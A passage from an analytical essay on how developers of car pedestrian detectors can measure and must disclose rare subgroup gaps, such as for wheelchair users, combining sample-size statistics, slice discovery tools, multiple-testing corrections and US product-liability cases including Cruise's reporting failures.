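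A developer can also work out in advance how many people to test. Suppose the developer already knows that the miss rate for everyone else is 10%, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if the subgroup's rate is really 20%. (Statisticians call this 80% power.) At the usual 5% threshold for significance, the standard approximation is

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is 10% and p₁ is 20%. The answer is about 86 members of the subgroup. If they make up 0.1% of pedestrians, the developer would have to film about 86,000 people to get them, more than twice the number in the whole of CityPersons.

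The number of members needed depends heavily on the size of the gap. Detecting a true rate of 15% would take about 316 members, while detecting a rate of 50% would take about seven, though the formula is crude for samples that small. Even a modest test set can therefore expose a very large gap if someone has labelled the subgroup, but moderate gaps stay hidden.

Adding more cases from common groups to a test set does little to make a comparison with a rare group more precise. Li and colleagues worried that the imbalance between adults and children might affect their findings, so they repeated the analysis with random samples of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the adults. The gap in miss rates remained significant every time. This is a fair check that the surplus of adults didn't create the gap, but it can't make up for the shortage of children. For a detector with the study's average miss rates,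 the margin of error on the gap is about 4.0 points with all 19,524 adults and 4.2 points with a fifth of them, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only 591 children.

### Datasets of people with mobility aids

Several teams have tried to add the missing people to datasets. For X-World, Zhang and colleagues added wheelchair and cane users to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They designed 28 mobility aids and recorded 72,000 images across five virtual towns, in varied weather and light. Of the 224,951 simulated pedestrians, 18,803 use wheelchairs, which is more than any camera car is likely to record.

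The team also collected 383 real images from online videos to test whether models trained in simulation work on real scenes. They scored how accurately each model traced people's outlines, from 0 to 100. On real wheelchair users, a model scored 5.1 after training on simulated images alone, 28.2 after training on real images, and 30.3 after training on both. Simulated images were a very poor replacement for real ones, though adding them may have helped slightly. The two-point improvement is uncertain because the real images show only 264 wheelchair users in total.

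Sharma and colleagues' BGVP dataset contains internet photographs of a wide variety of people. But if people with disabilities are spread evenly through it, only about 90 of them appear in the 196 test images, and not all of them use wheelchairs.

Two other teams filmed their own footage. Mohr and colleagues recorded 17 hours of video over three days in 2022 at a crossing on the campus of Graz University of Technology. Their 12,186 frames contain 5,985 labelled images of wheelchair users. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, recorded more than 28,000 frames in one day in a car park at Polytechnique Montréal. Both teams used raised cameras like those that monitor traffic, so the footage shows people from a different angle than a car's camera would.

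Neither team filmed people who need mobility aids. The Graz volunteers were 34 able-bodied people, and the PMMA volunteers were graduate students who took turns with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. Mohr and colleagues cite privacy as their reason. Publishing recognisable images of people at a rehabilitation centre would expose their medical conditions, and blurring them would give a detector clues about where they are.

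Acting probably distorts the variety of people and wheelchairs more than it distorts any single image. A student in a wheelchair has much the same outline as anyone of similar build in the same chair. But graduate students are mostly young adults, and three wheelchairs can't represent the variety on the street, which includes large powered chairs and chairs hung with shopping bags. The variety of chairs seems to matter. In X-World's simulated tests, the model's score for wheelchair users fell from 38.0 to 26.0 when the test used mobility aid designs absent from its training data.

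The volunteers' movement is even less reliable. Someone who has used a wheelchair for years will push, turn and approach a kerb differently from someone who first sat in one that morning, and a person who needs a cane puts weight on it. Mohr and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers won't move like real users. This affects the tracker, which predicts movement, more than the detector.

Both datasets also contain many images of very few people. In one of PMMA's test videos, 7,770 boxes around cane users come from three tracks, each following one person from frame to frame. All 1,569 boxes around people alone in a wheelchair come from a single track. The camera recorded up to 15 frames a second, and neighbouring frames show the same student in the same chair, clothes and light, so a detector that succeeds on one frame will nearly always succeed on the next. For predicting how the detector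 will do with other wheelchair users, the 1,569 boxes are close to a sample of one. Even if it found the student in every frame, the 3/n rule would put its true miss rate below 0.2% only if the boxes were independent examples.

Statisticians correct for such repetition by calculating an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of images per person, and ρ is how similar the results are for images of the same person, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). The Graz test set has 1,660 labelled images of wheelchair users from at most 34 people, or about 49 images each. The images are equivalent to about 290 independent cases if ρ is 0.1, and about 67 if ρ is 0.5.

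The correction reduces how much one can conclude. One of the detectors that Mohr and colleagues trained missed 2.4% of the wheelchair images. If every image were a separate case, the margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points, but with 67 cases it is nearly 4. To limit the problem, the team labelled frames four seconds apart instead of consecutive ones, and divided the recordings so that few people would appear in both the training and test images. These precautions are sensible, but the images still show only 34 people.

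### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is deliberate oversampling. A developer who needs 86 wheelchair users can recruit 86 of them instead of filming 86,000 pedestrians. This takes time and money, the participants must agree to the use of their images, and volunteers may differ from wheelchair users in general. The expense still doesn't seem unreasonable for a company about to sell a safety system, and the fictional engineer's three months might well be long enough.

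Oversampling also distorts the overall average unless the developer weights each group by its true share of the population. Suppose a test set has 1,000 ordinary pedestrians, of whom the detector misses 10%, and 100 wheelchair users, of whom it misses 50%. The unweighted miss rate is 13.6%. If wheelchair users are 0.1% of the people on the street, the correct rate is 10.04%.

Oversampling can also be done without collecting new images, by showing the detector the existing rare ones more often during training. Katare, Noguero and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Road Users by Addressing Class Imbalance*, combined this with altered copies of images and heavier penalties for mistakes on rare classes. On nuScenes, the overlap between predicted and true areas rose from 71.3% to 75.6% for one type of model and from 74.9% to 79.2% for another. But the study focused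 on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who are all far more common than wheelchair users. Repeating images of 35 wheelchairs adds no new wheelchairs to the training data and no wheelchair users to the test set.

Reducing bias may also lower overall performance. Katare and colleagues cite an evaluation of 17 bias-reduction methods that found performance fell in more than half of the scenarios. That evaluation covered decision-making tasks rather than cameras, so it is only weak evidence about pedestrian detectors.

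In simulation, a developer can render the same person at the same distance and in the same light, once on foot and once in a wheelchair, which is almost impossible to arrange on a real street. That would remove the doubt about whether the engineer's wheelchair users were further away or in worse light. But a detector might miss a simulated wheelchair because of how the software drew it, and the poor transfer in X-World is a reason to distrust good results too. Simulation is probably most useful for deciding which real tests to run.

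Track tests cover the whole car, but the standard ones always dress the dummy in the same clothes so that every car gets the same test. Repeating the test makes the result for that dummy in those clothes more precise but adds no variety. Each new outfit, posture or wheelchair needs its own set of runs with every car.

Statistical models can also get more out of a few cases by borrowing strength, which means using results from other groups to steady the estimate for a small one. In a simple version, the analyst treats the miss rate for everyone else as if it were worth k extra observations of the subgroup:

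estimate = (misses in subgroup + k × miss rate for everyone else) / (people in subgroup + k)

The engineer had 4 misses among 20 wheelchair users and a miss rate of 5% for everyone else. If k is 40, the estimate is (4 + 2) / 60, or 10%. If k is 180, it is (4 + 9) / 200, or 6.5%. Analysts can estimate k from how much the miss rate varies across many subgroups. When the rate hardly varies, k is large, because an unusual result is then more likely to be a fluke.

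Across many subgroups, this usually gives more accurate estimates than the raw rates do. But it pulls every subgroup's estimate towards the others, so it works worst for a subgroup that really is different, as people in wheelchairs may well be from people on foot. A developer who reported only the 6.5% would have shrunk a 15-point gap to 1.5 points without testing another person. Anyone who discloses a modelled estimate should therefore give the raw count beside it.

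## When a developer can be said to know of a gap

The fictional engineer has one result, four misses among twenty wheelchair users, and three months until the cars go on sale. A statistician would want a second test before accepting that the gap is real. A court might decide that the company already knew enough to owe a warning, and might decide the same about a rival that never tested wheelchair users.

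### How gaps come to light

A planned subgroup test is the most orderly way to find a gap. *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing models that predict patients' medical risks, has the auditor choose the deciding measure before seeing any results. It flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them. The flag means that the model's performance on that group is unknown, but a developer could easily misread it as evidence that there is no gap.

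Once a system is on the road, near misses supply far more data than crashes. Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors controlled, identified 1,113 reports of conflicts between its cars and pedestrians, and only five involved a collision. These figures come from *ODI Resume* (2025), in which the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed an investigation. If 1% of the conflicts had involved wheelchair users, there would have been about eleven cases to study, but the five collisions would probably have included none. However, a car can't record a conflict with someone it never detected, so staff have to find those cases some other way.

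Complaints can help, because pedestrians know when they have had to jump out of a car's way. But 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians* cites emails from the San Francisco mayor's office saying that NHTSA had no easy way for people to report unsafe driving by autonomous vehicles. The agency therefore relied partly on bystanders' videos. When it opened the Cruise investigation in October 2023, two of the four incidents came from videos on public websites. The article describes one in which a Cruise car accelerated into a crosswalk while two women and two children were crossing.

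Outside researchers find gaps too, as IIHS did with reflective strips, but they usually have to wait until the car is on sale.

### Searching for groups nobody thought to test

A planned test covers only the subgroups that someone thought of and labelled. Slice discovery algorithms are intended to find failures beyond those subgroups. Without using subgroup labels, they search a model's results for slices (sets of examples that share some feature) with many errors. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a slice discovery algorithm with three steps.

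Domino first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it close to similar images. It uses a model such as CLIP, trained on pairs of images and text, so phrases have positions in the same space as images.

It then sorts the images into slices. Each slice has a typical position in the space, a typical mix of correct answers and a typical mix of model outputs. The algorithm adjusts the slices to make this total as large as possible:

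Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here j is a slice, zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is its correct answer and ŷᵢ is the model's output. If γ is zero, the last two terms drop out and the algorithm groups images only by appearance. A larger γ makes it group images by the kind of error as well.

Finally, Domino names each slice. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. If someone deleted the engineer's wheelchair labels, Domino would ideally gather several of the missed people into one slice and name it "wheelchair".

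A developer who searches for weak groups with an automated tool could easily miss a rare one. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known weak slices, which are subsets of data on which a model performs poorly. Their tool, Domino, identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In their tests on rare groups in natural images, it ranked the correct name for the group first about 35% of the time. Those groups made up between 1% and 10% of their class. If wheelchair users are one pedestrian in a thousand, they are ten times rarer than the rarest group in the tests. The researchers warn that the tool could give developers a false sense of security.

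The search also has to use images the model did not see in training. As *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains, deep learning models often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the few mistakes they make on it reveal little about new cases.

Even a convincing slice can lead people to the wrong group. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students slices from Domino, slices from another algorithm called PlaneSpot, and randomly chosen errors as a baseline. The students wrote down which group they thought the model failed on. The researchers then collected a wider sample of images matching each description and counted the guess as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than usual. With Domino, 73% of the guesses were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35%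 for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over the baseline was statistically significant.

How closely a slice matched its description made little difference to how often the guesses were correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice matched the student's description, 60% of the guesses were correct, about the same as for all slices from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithms select for errors. Suppose a detector finds 380 of 400 wheelchair users. An algorithm could gather the 20 it missed into a single slice, and anyone looking at that slice would think the detector fails on wheelchair users, although it misses only 5% of them.

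*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats these algorithms as a source of hypotheses, and offers a separate tool that collects all the examples of a named group so that a developer can test those hypotheses. Separating the two steps seems right, because a slice gives the developer a reason to test the model on wheelchair users but doesn't supply its miss rate for them.

### Ten false alarms in two hundred tests

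If a developer tests 200 subgroups at the usual 5% level and the detector in fact works equally well on all of them, about ten will look significantly worse by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting no false alarms is 0.95^200, or about one in 28,000.

A more realistic case has some real gaps among the 200. If there are ten, and each test has an 80% chance of catching a real one, the developer will flag about eight real gaps and 9.5 false ones, so more than half of the flagged gaps will be false.

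The bluntest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 200 tests, each p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no gap, must be below 0.025%. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) and *KAISEN* both use a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The analyst ranks the subgroups from smallest p-value to largest. For 200 tests, the limit is 0.025% for the first subgroup, 0.05% for the second, and so on in equal steps. The analyst finds the last subgroup whose p-value is within its limit, then flags it and every subgroup before it.

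The engineer's p-value was about 1.6%. If the engineer had tested 200 subgroups, that result would remain significant under Benjamini–Hochberg only if at least 64 of them had p-values that low. Under Bonferroni, the detector would have to miss seven of the twenty wheelchair users, or 35%, for the gap to be significant.

These corrections affect rare groups most, because small samples seldom produce very low p-values. They are also easy to abuse. A developer could hide an awkward result by adding a hundred pointless subgroups to the audit, which would make the significance threshold stricter for every subgroup. Anyone who relies on a correction should therefore disclose how many tests it covers and how the developer chose them.

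An audit can do more than flag groups or leave them unflagged. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test data to see how much the results vary. This gives limits on the gaps for many groups at once, so a developer can flag the groups that do badly and certify the groups where performance is adequate. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether a gap exceeds a chosen tolerance instead of whether it differs from zero. That is usually the better test for disclosure, because a gap of half a point doesn't need a warning. It also requires stronger evidence. If the company tolerates a gap of 5 points, the engineer has to rule out a true miss rate of 10%, and a detector with that rate would miss four or more of twenty people about 13% of the time.

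The best remedy for false alarms is a second test on fresh data. The engineer would write down a single hypothesis, that the detector misses wheelchair users more often than others, and check it on people who were not in the first test. Testing only one hypothesis requires no correction for multiple comparisons. In the mixed example above, retesting all 17 or 18 flagged groups at the same 5% level would leave about six real gaps and, on average, 0.5 false ones.

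The second test should be larger than the first result suggests, because a finding that stands out among many is likely to be exaggerated. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 26 wheelchair users would be enough if the true miss rate were 20%, but about 185 would be needed if it were 10%. They have to be new people, not new frames of the same twenty.

### From suspicion to confirmed gap

These kinds of evidence form a ladder of certainty.

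| Level | What the developer has | In the fictional case |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | A reason to think the system does worse on a subgroup, but no usable error rate for it | A complaint, or a slice of missed people that includes several wheelchairs |
| Internal estimate | An error rate from the developer's own system, based on a small or exploratory test | The detector misses 4 of 20 wheelchair users |
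| Confirmed gap | A gap above a tolerance fixed in advance, found again in new people | The detector misses 36 of 200 newly recruited wheelchair users |

The ladder measures how sure the developer is that a gap exists, not how severe the gap is. A suspicion that a car cannot detect children at all deserves faster action than a confirmed gap of two points. A total failure can also move up the ladder quickly, as it did after a dozen or so runs per car with reflective strips. A gap can move back down, as the skin-tone gap did when the result was revised.

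The ladder is hard to use as a legal test because the developer decides how far up it to go. Each step costs money, and a company that doesn't recruit the 200 wheelchair users won't have a confirmed gap. The same problem has come up before in product liability law.

### What the law treats a maker as knowing

Actual knowledge is what a maker knew, and constructive knowledge is what the law treats the maker as knowing because reasonable care would have revealed it. In *Anderson*, the California Supreme Court held that a failure-to-warn claim requires one or the other, even under strict liability.

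The engineer's result could well be enough to establish actual knowledge. The legal elements refer to a risk and do not require a p-value below 5% or a second test. The law also generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job, so it would not help the managers that the engineer never told them. The weakness of the evidence would still matter to whether a reasonable company would have warned by then.

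A company can be held to have constructive knowledge of a hazard it didn't look for. The leading case is the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp.* (1973). Clarence Borel installed insulation for 33 years and died of diseases caused by asbestos. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his fellow workers believed that it dissolved in the lungs. The medical literature had recorded asbestosis since 1924, and by the mid-1930s the hazard was universally accepted. The court upheld the jury's verdict against the manufacturers. It held them to the knowledge and skill of an expert, which meant keeping up with the science, and also required them to test their products in proportion to the danger.

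According to ELR's summary of *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), the manufacturers had done neither. The same court repeated the standard in *Dartez v. Fibreboard* (1985), writing that manufacturers "are presumed to know the results of all such advances", as quoted in a later legal brief on Trellis.

The evidence in *Borel* included a 1945 survey of insulation workers in naval shipyards. The researchers found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and doctors usually can't diagnose asbestosis until ten to twenty years after exposure begins, so the survey had almost no chance of finding the harm. Similarly, a pedestrian detector's high score on a test set with no wheelchair users doesn't show that it can detect them, and an expert should notice this.

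Under the expert standard, a company can hardly deny knowing that camera-based detectors tend to miss children more often than adults, because researchers have published that result repeatedly. Those studies don't establish the rate for the company's own detector, so the duty to test also matters. If a system decides whether a car brakes, testing in proportion to the danger should cover at least the obvious groups. A company that deliberately avoids or stops such research, as Hawaii accused the makers of the blood thinner Plavix of doing, is in a worse position than one that overlooked the need for it.

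*Anderson* allows a maker to defend itself with "state-of-the-art" evidence that nobody could have discovered the risk at the time. Without this evidence, the court reasoned, a manufacturer would become the "virtual insurer" of its product. The opinion quotes an earlier case about a weedkiller that harmed some users, in which the judges refused to require warnings of "unknown and unknowable allergies, sensitivities and idiosyncrasies". In a case about prescription drugs, the court had also worried that liability for unknowable risks would discourage companies from developing new products. In *Carlin v. Superior Court*, it later confirmed that a drug maker can be strictly liable for failing to warn of dangers that were known or "reasonably scientifically knowable".

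This defence suits drugs better than detectors. A toxic effect may be impossible to detect until the science advances, whereas anyone with a camera and enough volunteers can measure a miss rate for wheelchair users, even if nobody has done so yet. A developer has a better argument when the detector fails on an odd combination that nobody had reason to test, such as people carrying a particular kind of umbrella at dusk. Each such group is easy to test once someone has thought of it, but nobody could think of them all.

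That argument may weaken as slice discovery improves, because a court could ask why the developer didn't run a standard search. Today's algorithms miss so many weak slices that a search that finds none is little evidence in the developer's favour.

Ignorance doesn't always protect a maker from other claims either. In *Linda M. Green v. Smith & Nephew AHP, Inc* (2000), the Wisconsin Court of Appeals considered a hospital worker's allergy to latex gloves. The link between the gloves and the allergy was essentially unknown when the company made them, so she didn't argue that it should have warned her. She claimed that the gloves were defective, and won. Under Wisconsin law at the time, that claim didn't require her to show that the harm was foreseeable.

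### What Cruise knew about children

In November 2023, The Intercept reported that an internal Cruise safety assessment had warned that the company's cars might not take extra care around children. Cruise lacked data on how children behave in traffic, for instance when a child suddenly breaks away from an adult or falls over. In one test, a car hit a toddler-sized dummy at 28 mph. Cruise had reduced its driving during the day, when more children are on the streets, but it kept its driverless taxis in service.

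Cruise denied that its cars failed to detect children or take appropriate care around them. It estimated the risk at one collision with a child per 300 million miles and said none had happened on the road.

In the dummy test, the car detected the dummy but still clipped it with a side mirror. 404 Media later summed up the report as showing that the cars struggled to detect children, which isn't quite what that test showed. The problem was what the car did after detecting the dummy, and a miss rate measured on photographs would not have revealed it.

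The evidence about children falls between a suspicion and an internal estimate on the ladder. The assessment identified a subgroup and a plausible reason for concern, but one collision with a dummy isn't enough to calculate a rate, or to compare children with adults when no adult dummy was put through the same test. The figure of 300 million miles is an estimate of risk, but it can't have come from driving experience alone. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive about 900 million miles without hitting a child to support it, far more than Cruise ever drove.

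Legally, Cruise looks much closer to having actual knowledge. Its staff had written the risk down, and if it cut daytime driving to protect children, it took the risk seriously enough to give up business. A company would struggle to argue that a finding was strong enough to justify changing its operations but too uncertain to mention to the city where it operated. The missing data doesn't excuse silence either, because Cruise could have said with certainty that it had too little data on children to know how safe its cars were around them.

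There were also less definite warnings inside the company. Mathews (2024) interviewed former employees for a *Fortune* article on Cruise's collapse. One thought the internal database held too many "unwanted public interactions" and said that the cars couldn't detect objects close to the ground. Staff joked that a car might run over the mayor's cat. Another former employee said that Cruise had tested the cars thoroughly before their commercial launch. Recollections like these, given after a scandal, show at most that some staff suspected a problem.

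### The dragging accident

Cruise's penalties came from a different failure. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car did not detect that she was underneath, so it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees had seen the full video by early the next morning. In meetings with regulators that day, they tried to play it but didn't describe the dragging, and connection problems kept some officials from seeing that part. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video the same day, but its written report left out the dragging, even though the form asked for post-crash details. A second report, on 11 October, also left it out. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. According to a staff declaration to the California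 Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services, the commission didn't receive the video until 19 October, two weeks after it asked for information.

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Three financial penalties followed in 2024:

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
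|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | Submitting a false record to influence an investigation |

Claims Journal (2024) reported that the commission's penalty was the maximum of $7,500 a day. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and the CPUC asked in a ruling why it shouldn't pay more. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) describes the criminal fine as part of a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks the terms. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, well below the $8 million to $12 million that Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman. Losing the permit and public trust probably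 cost Cruise far more, and the company has since stopped operating.

None of these penalties concerned the documents about children, so regulators did not punish Cruise for hiding a known weakness. The law firm that Cruise hired to investigate the accident did not review the safety of the cars either, according to Luu's notes on the firm's report.

Concealing an event and failing to publish a weakness are different wrongs. The dragging was on video, so no further test could have made Cruise more certain of it, and the company was asked to describe it on a form. The risk to children was a judgment about future accidents, based on limited data, and Cruise was not asked to report it on any comparable form. A duty to report events can be strict and set a short deadline because it leaves little to interpret, but a duty to disclose weaknesses has to specify how much evidence is enough.

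The accident led Cruise to formally disclose one weakness. On 7 November, after the defect had injured someone, it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It explained that after a collision a car might try to pull over when it should stay still, including when a pedestrian was low on the ground in its path.

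## How many people must be at risk before a warning is owed

A developer who has confirmed a gap may still argue that it affects too few people to need a warning. Makers of deodorants, shampoos and medicines have long argued the same about customers with rare allergies. Some American courts agreed and looked mainly at how many people the product harmed. Others considered how severe the harm was and what the maker knew.

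Noel's *The Duty to Warn Allergic Users of Products* defines an allergic reaction, for legal purposes, as one that affects only a minority of the people exposed to a substance. Because this definition leaves out the biology, it is easier to compare allergic reactions with the failures of other products that work for most people and fail for a few.

### A substantial number of people

The usual starting point is the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of American case law, which courts may follow or ignore. Section 402A (1965) makes sellers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products. Under comment j to that section, a seller must warn about an ingredient if a "substantial number of the population" are allergic to it and the seller knows, or should know, of the danger. The Institute did not define "substantial". The danger must also be one that consumers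 don't generally know about, or the ingredient one they wouldn't expect to find. Sellers needn't warn about common allergies, such as those to eggs or strawberries.

The Supreme Court of Utah faced this question in *Bennett v. Pilot Products Co., Inc* (1951). A beautician had applied a permanent wave lotion and a fixative with her bare hands, as the instructions directed. After seven or eight uses in a week, she developed dermatitis, was hospitalized, and eventually had to leave the profession. Tests showed that she reacted only to the mixture, not to either product alone. According to the evidence, an ingredient of the lotion caused a reaction in one woman in 1,000.

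She lost, and later courts cited the case in support of a numerical test. But the judges relied mainly on foreseeability. They found no evidence that the maker knew of the danger, and held that a maker may assume its users are normal. Justice Wade agreed with the result because that evidence was missing, but objected to the rest of the reasoning. He wrote that a maker who has reason to believe one customer in 1,000 will suffer harm can obviously foresee it, and that whether it must warn customers is a separate question of public policy. That seems right, and it means a developer who has measured a gap can't call the resulting harm unforeseeable just because it is rare.

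The share of customers affected mattered more directly in *Kaempfe v. Lehn & Fink Products Corp* (1964), decided by the New York Appellate Division. A 19-year-old woman developed a severe rash, which eventually healed, from a spray deodorant called Etiquet. She was allergic to aluminium sulphate, an ingredient in nearly all deodorants. The label named it and called the product "Safe for normal skin". According to PastPaperHero's *Kaempfe v. Lehn & Fink Prods. Corp*, the maker had received four complaints for about 600,000 units sold, or one per 150,000.

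The New York Appellate Division held that the maker was not liable. It relied on a draft of comment j and ruled that a supplier of a useful and reasonably safe product owes no special warning to a "mere microscopic fraction of potential users". The judges reasoned that the law requires people to guard against probabilities, and that a supplier is not an insurer against every remote possibility.

The numbers were smaller still in the Tenth Circuit's *Merrill v. Beaute Vues Corporation* (1956), in which a woman's vision deteriorated after she used a home permanent. The jury awarded her $45,000, but the trial judge set the verdict aside and the appeals court agreed. The industry had sold more than 500 million packages with the same active ingredient, and the evidence showed only two similar injuries to the optic nerve. The court held that a maker isn't liable to an "unknown few" who don't belong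 to an identifiable class it could effectively warn. It attributed such injuries to the person's unusual susceptibility rather than to the product.

Judge Murrah accepted the result but thought the law was behind the science. Doctors already recognised allergic people as a group, and he wanted courts to do the same. He thought a manufacturer's duty to warn that group would then be "too plain for doubt". But he would not have extended the duty to one isolated person among millions.

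*Mountain v. Procter and Gamble Company* (E.D. Wis. 1970) shows how much the number of recorded cases can depend on who verifies them. Elizabeth Mountain had a severe allergic reaction to Head and Shoulders shampoo. Procter & Gamble had sold about 225 million units and received 630 complaints, but its verification process attributed only three of them to an allergy to the shampoo. That is a rate of one in 75 million units. If all 630 complaints had been genuine, the rate would have been about one in 357,000, or 210 times as high. The judge, who had heard the evidence, found the company's process accurate, but a developer that verifies its own failures has an interest in setting a demanding standard.

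The judge ruled that Procter & Gamble had no duty to warn because too few people were allergic and nobody could tell in advance who would react. He also thought that a warning for such a rare reaction would make all warnings less effective. This is a serious objection to long lists of rare failures, because a driver who has to read a list of two hundred subgroups will probably remember none of them.

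Mountain's lawyers also argued that the company should have run separate tests on people with inherited allergies or eczema, in effect a disaggregated evaluation. The judge answered that about 20% of the population had such allergies and 5% had such eczema, so the ordinary tests should have included both groups in their usual proportions. That is reasonable for a shampoo that had sold 3.5 million units in test markets alone, since about 175,000 of those would have gone to people with eczema. The same reasoning would fail for most pedestrian test sets, which include few wheelchair users or don't label them.

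### Gravity and knowledge

The Second Circuit's *Wright v. Carter Products* (1957) also concerned a deodorant containing aluminium sulphate, Arrid. Florence Wright had used it for about five years without trouble before she developed dermatitis, which tended to come back unless she kept treating it. Over four years, the maker sold more than 82 million jars and received 373 complaints of skin irritation, or about one for every 220,000 jars. The trial judge thought this too few to create a duty to warn.

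The Second Circuit disagreed, writing that duties to warn are not always "measured by solely quantitative standards". It drew on an earlier Massachusetts case about a dishwasher who got dermatitis from strong soap, in which the judges had said that an employer may have to guard against a danger even if most workers are not susceptible to it. The Second Circuit told the trial judge to consider how common the sensitivity was, how serious the injury could be, and how hard it would be to put an effective caution on the label. The judge also had to consider the maker's expertise and what it knew from complaints and from the Federal Trade Commission, which had found that Arrid caused dermatitis in some people.

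The court decided only that rarity alone couldn't rule out a duty to warn, and left open whether Arrid's maker had one. Wright's case survived with a lower complaint rate than the one that helped defeat Kaempfe's, though both involved the same ingredient and much the same injury. (The rates aren't strictly comparable, because a regular user buys several jars.) Arrid's maker had also advertised it as "safe" and "harmless", while the Etiquet label promised safety only for normal skin. But the main difference was that the Kaempfe court treated rarity as nearly decisive, while the Wright court treated it as one consideration among several.

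The Second Circuit went further in *Basko v. Sterling Drug Inc* (1969). Lydia Basko took three drugs for lupus, two of which contained chloroquine, and became almost totally blind. An expert estimated that chloroquine damaged the retina in under half a per cent of patients, "perhaps one in a thousand". The company first mentioned retinal damage on its product cards in 1960, after British researchers reported three cases, and in 1963 it wrote to 248,000 doctors. The jury had to decide whether these warnings were timely and adequate, and it found for the company.

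The Second Circuit ordered a new trial, partly because the trial judge had mishandled causation. It also found plain error in his repeated statements that the duty depended on an "appreciable number of users". The court held that a maker must warn of a serious danger even if it affects only a small number of unusually sensitive people. It quoted *Wright* in support but left out the word "solely". The original sentence means that numbers alone don't always settle the matter, but the shortened one suggests that they sometimes don't count at all.

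The rarest risk that required a warning was polio from an oral vaccine, in the Ninth Circuit's *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc* (1968). Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took the vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic in Montana in March 1963, six months after the US Surgeon General had put the risk at less than one case per million doses. He had symptoms of polio within thirty days and remained paralysed from the waist down. Wyeth printed extracts from the Surgeon General's report on a leaflet in each bottle of 100 doses, but the pharmacist who ran the clinic didn't read it, and the clinic's posters mentioned no risk.

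The trial judge told the jury that the vaccine only had to be reasonably safe "for use by the public as a whole", and Wyeth won. Davis argued that it had to be safe for him. The Ninth Circuit rejected that as a general rule, because it would make drug companies pay for every unexpected injury, but held that Wyeth had a duty to warn him. The court ordered a new trial, in which Davis would still have to prove that the vaccine had caused his polio. One judge dissented, because Wyeth had told the local medical society about the report and the society had decided to go ahead.

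Wyeth argued that a risk of less than one in a million was not unreasonable. The court refused to take this "purely statistical" view and asked whether the risk, given its size and seriousness, called for a real choice by the patient or a doctor. Wyeth replied that any sensible person would choose the vaccine, but the Surgeon General's figures cast doubt on this. Health officials expected about 7.6 cases of paralytic polio per million people under 20 that year, but only 0.9 per million among those over 20. An adult in an area with little polio was therefore about as likely to catch it naturally as from the vaccine.

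The test is materiality, meaning whether the information would be likely to affect a reasonable person's choice. Here the answer depended on age. According to the Surgeon General's report, the vaccine's risk was concentrated among adults and practically nonexistent for children, so the overall figure understated the danger to Davis, an adult. Adults also had less to gain from the vaccine. A warning based on the average for all ages would have misled adults, who most needed it.

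The Ninth Circuit also distinguished between risks to an identifiable group and risks that could fall on anyone. A maker who knows that people with a certain allergy will react can tell those people not to take the drug. If nobody can tell who is susceptible, as with the vaccine, the maker must tell everyone how large the risk is and let them decide. The court did not say when Wyeth's duty began, but held that it had begun by the time Davis took the vaccine.

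Neville (1969), in *Products Liability*, explains that the older rule rested on the ideas that a maker can't know how a hypersensitive person will react and that a drug's benefit to the public outweighs the harm to a few. *Davis* preserves that benefit, since a warning doesn't take the vaccine off the market. Neville calls the resulting duty "absolute" in the subtitle, which goes too far, because the court accepted that some known risks are too small relative to the benefits to require a warning. The Fifth Circuit adopted the *Davis* court's reasoning in 1974 in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, another polio vaccine case, according to LSU Law's *Court Rejects Nurses as Learned Intermediaries for Mass Immunizations*.

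| Case | Recorded rate | Injury | Outcome on the duty to warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bennett* (1951) | 1 in 1,000 women | Dermatitis that ended a career | None, because the maker could not foresee the harm |
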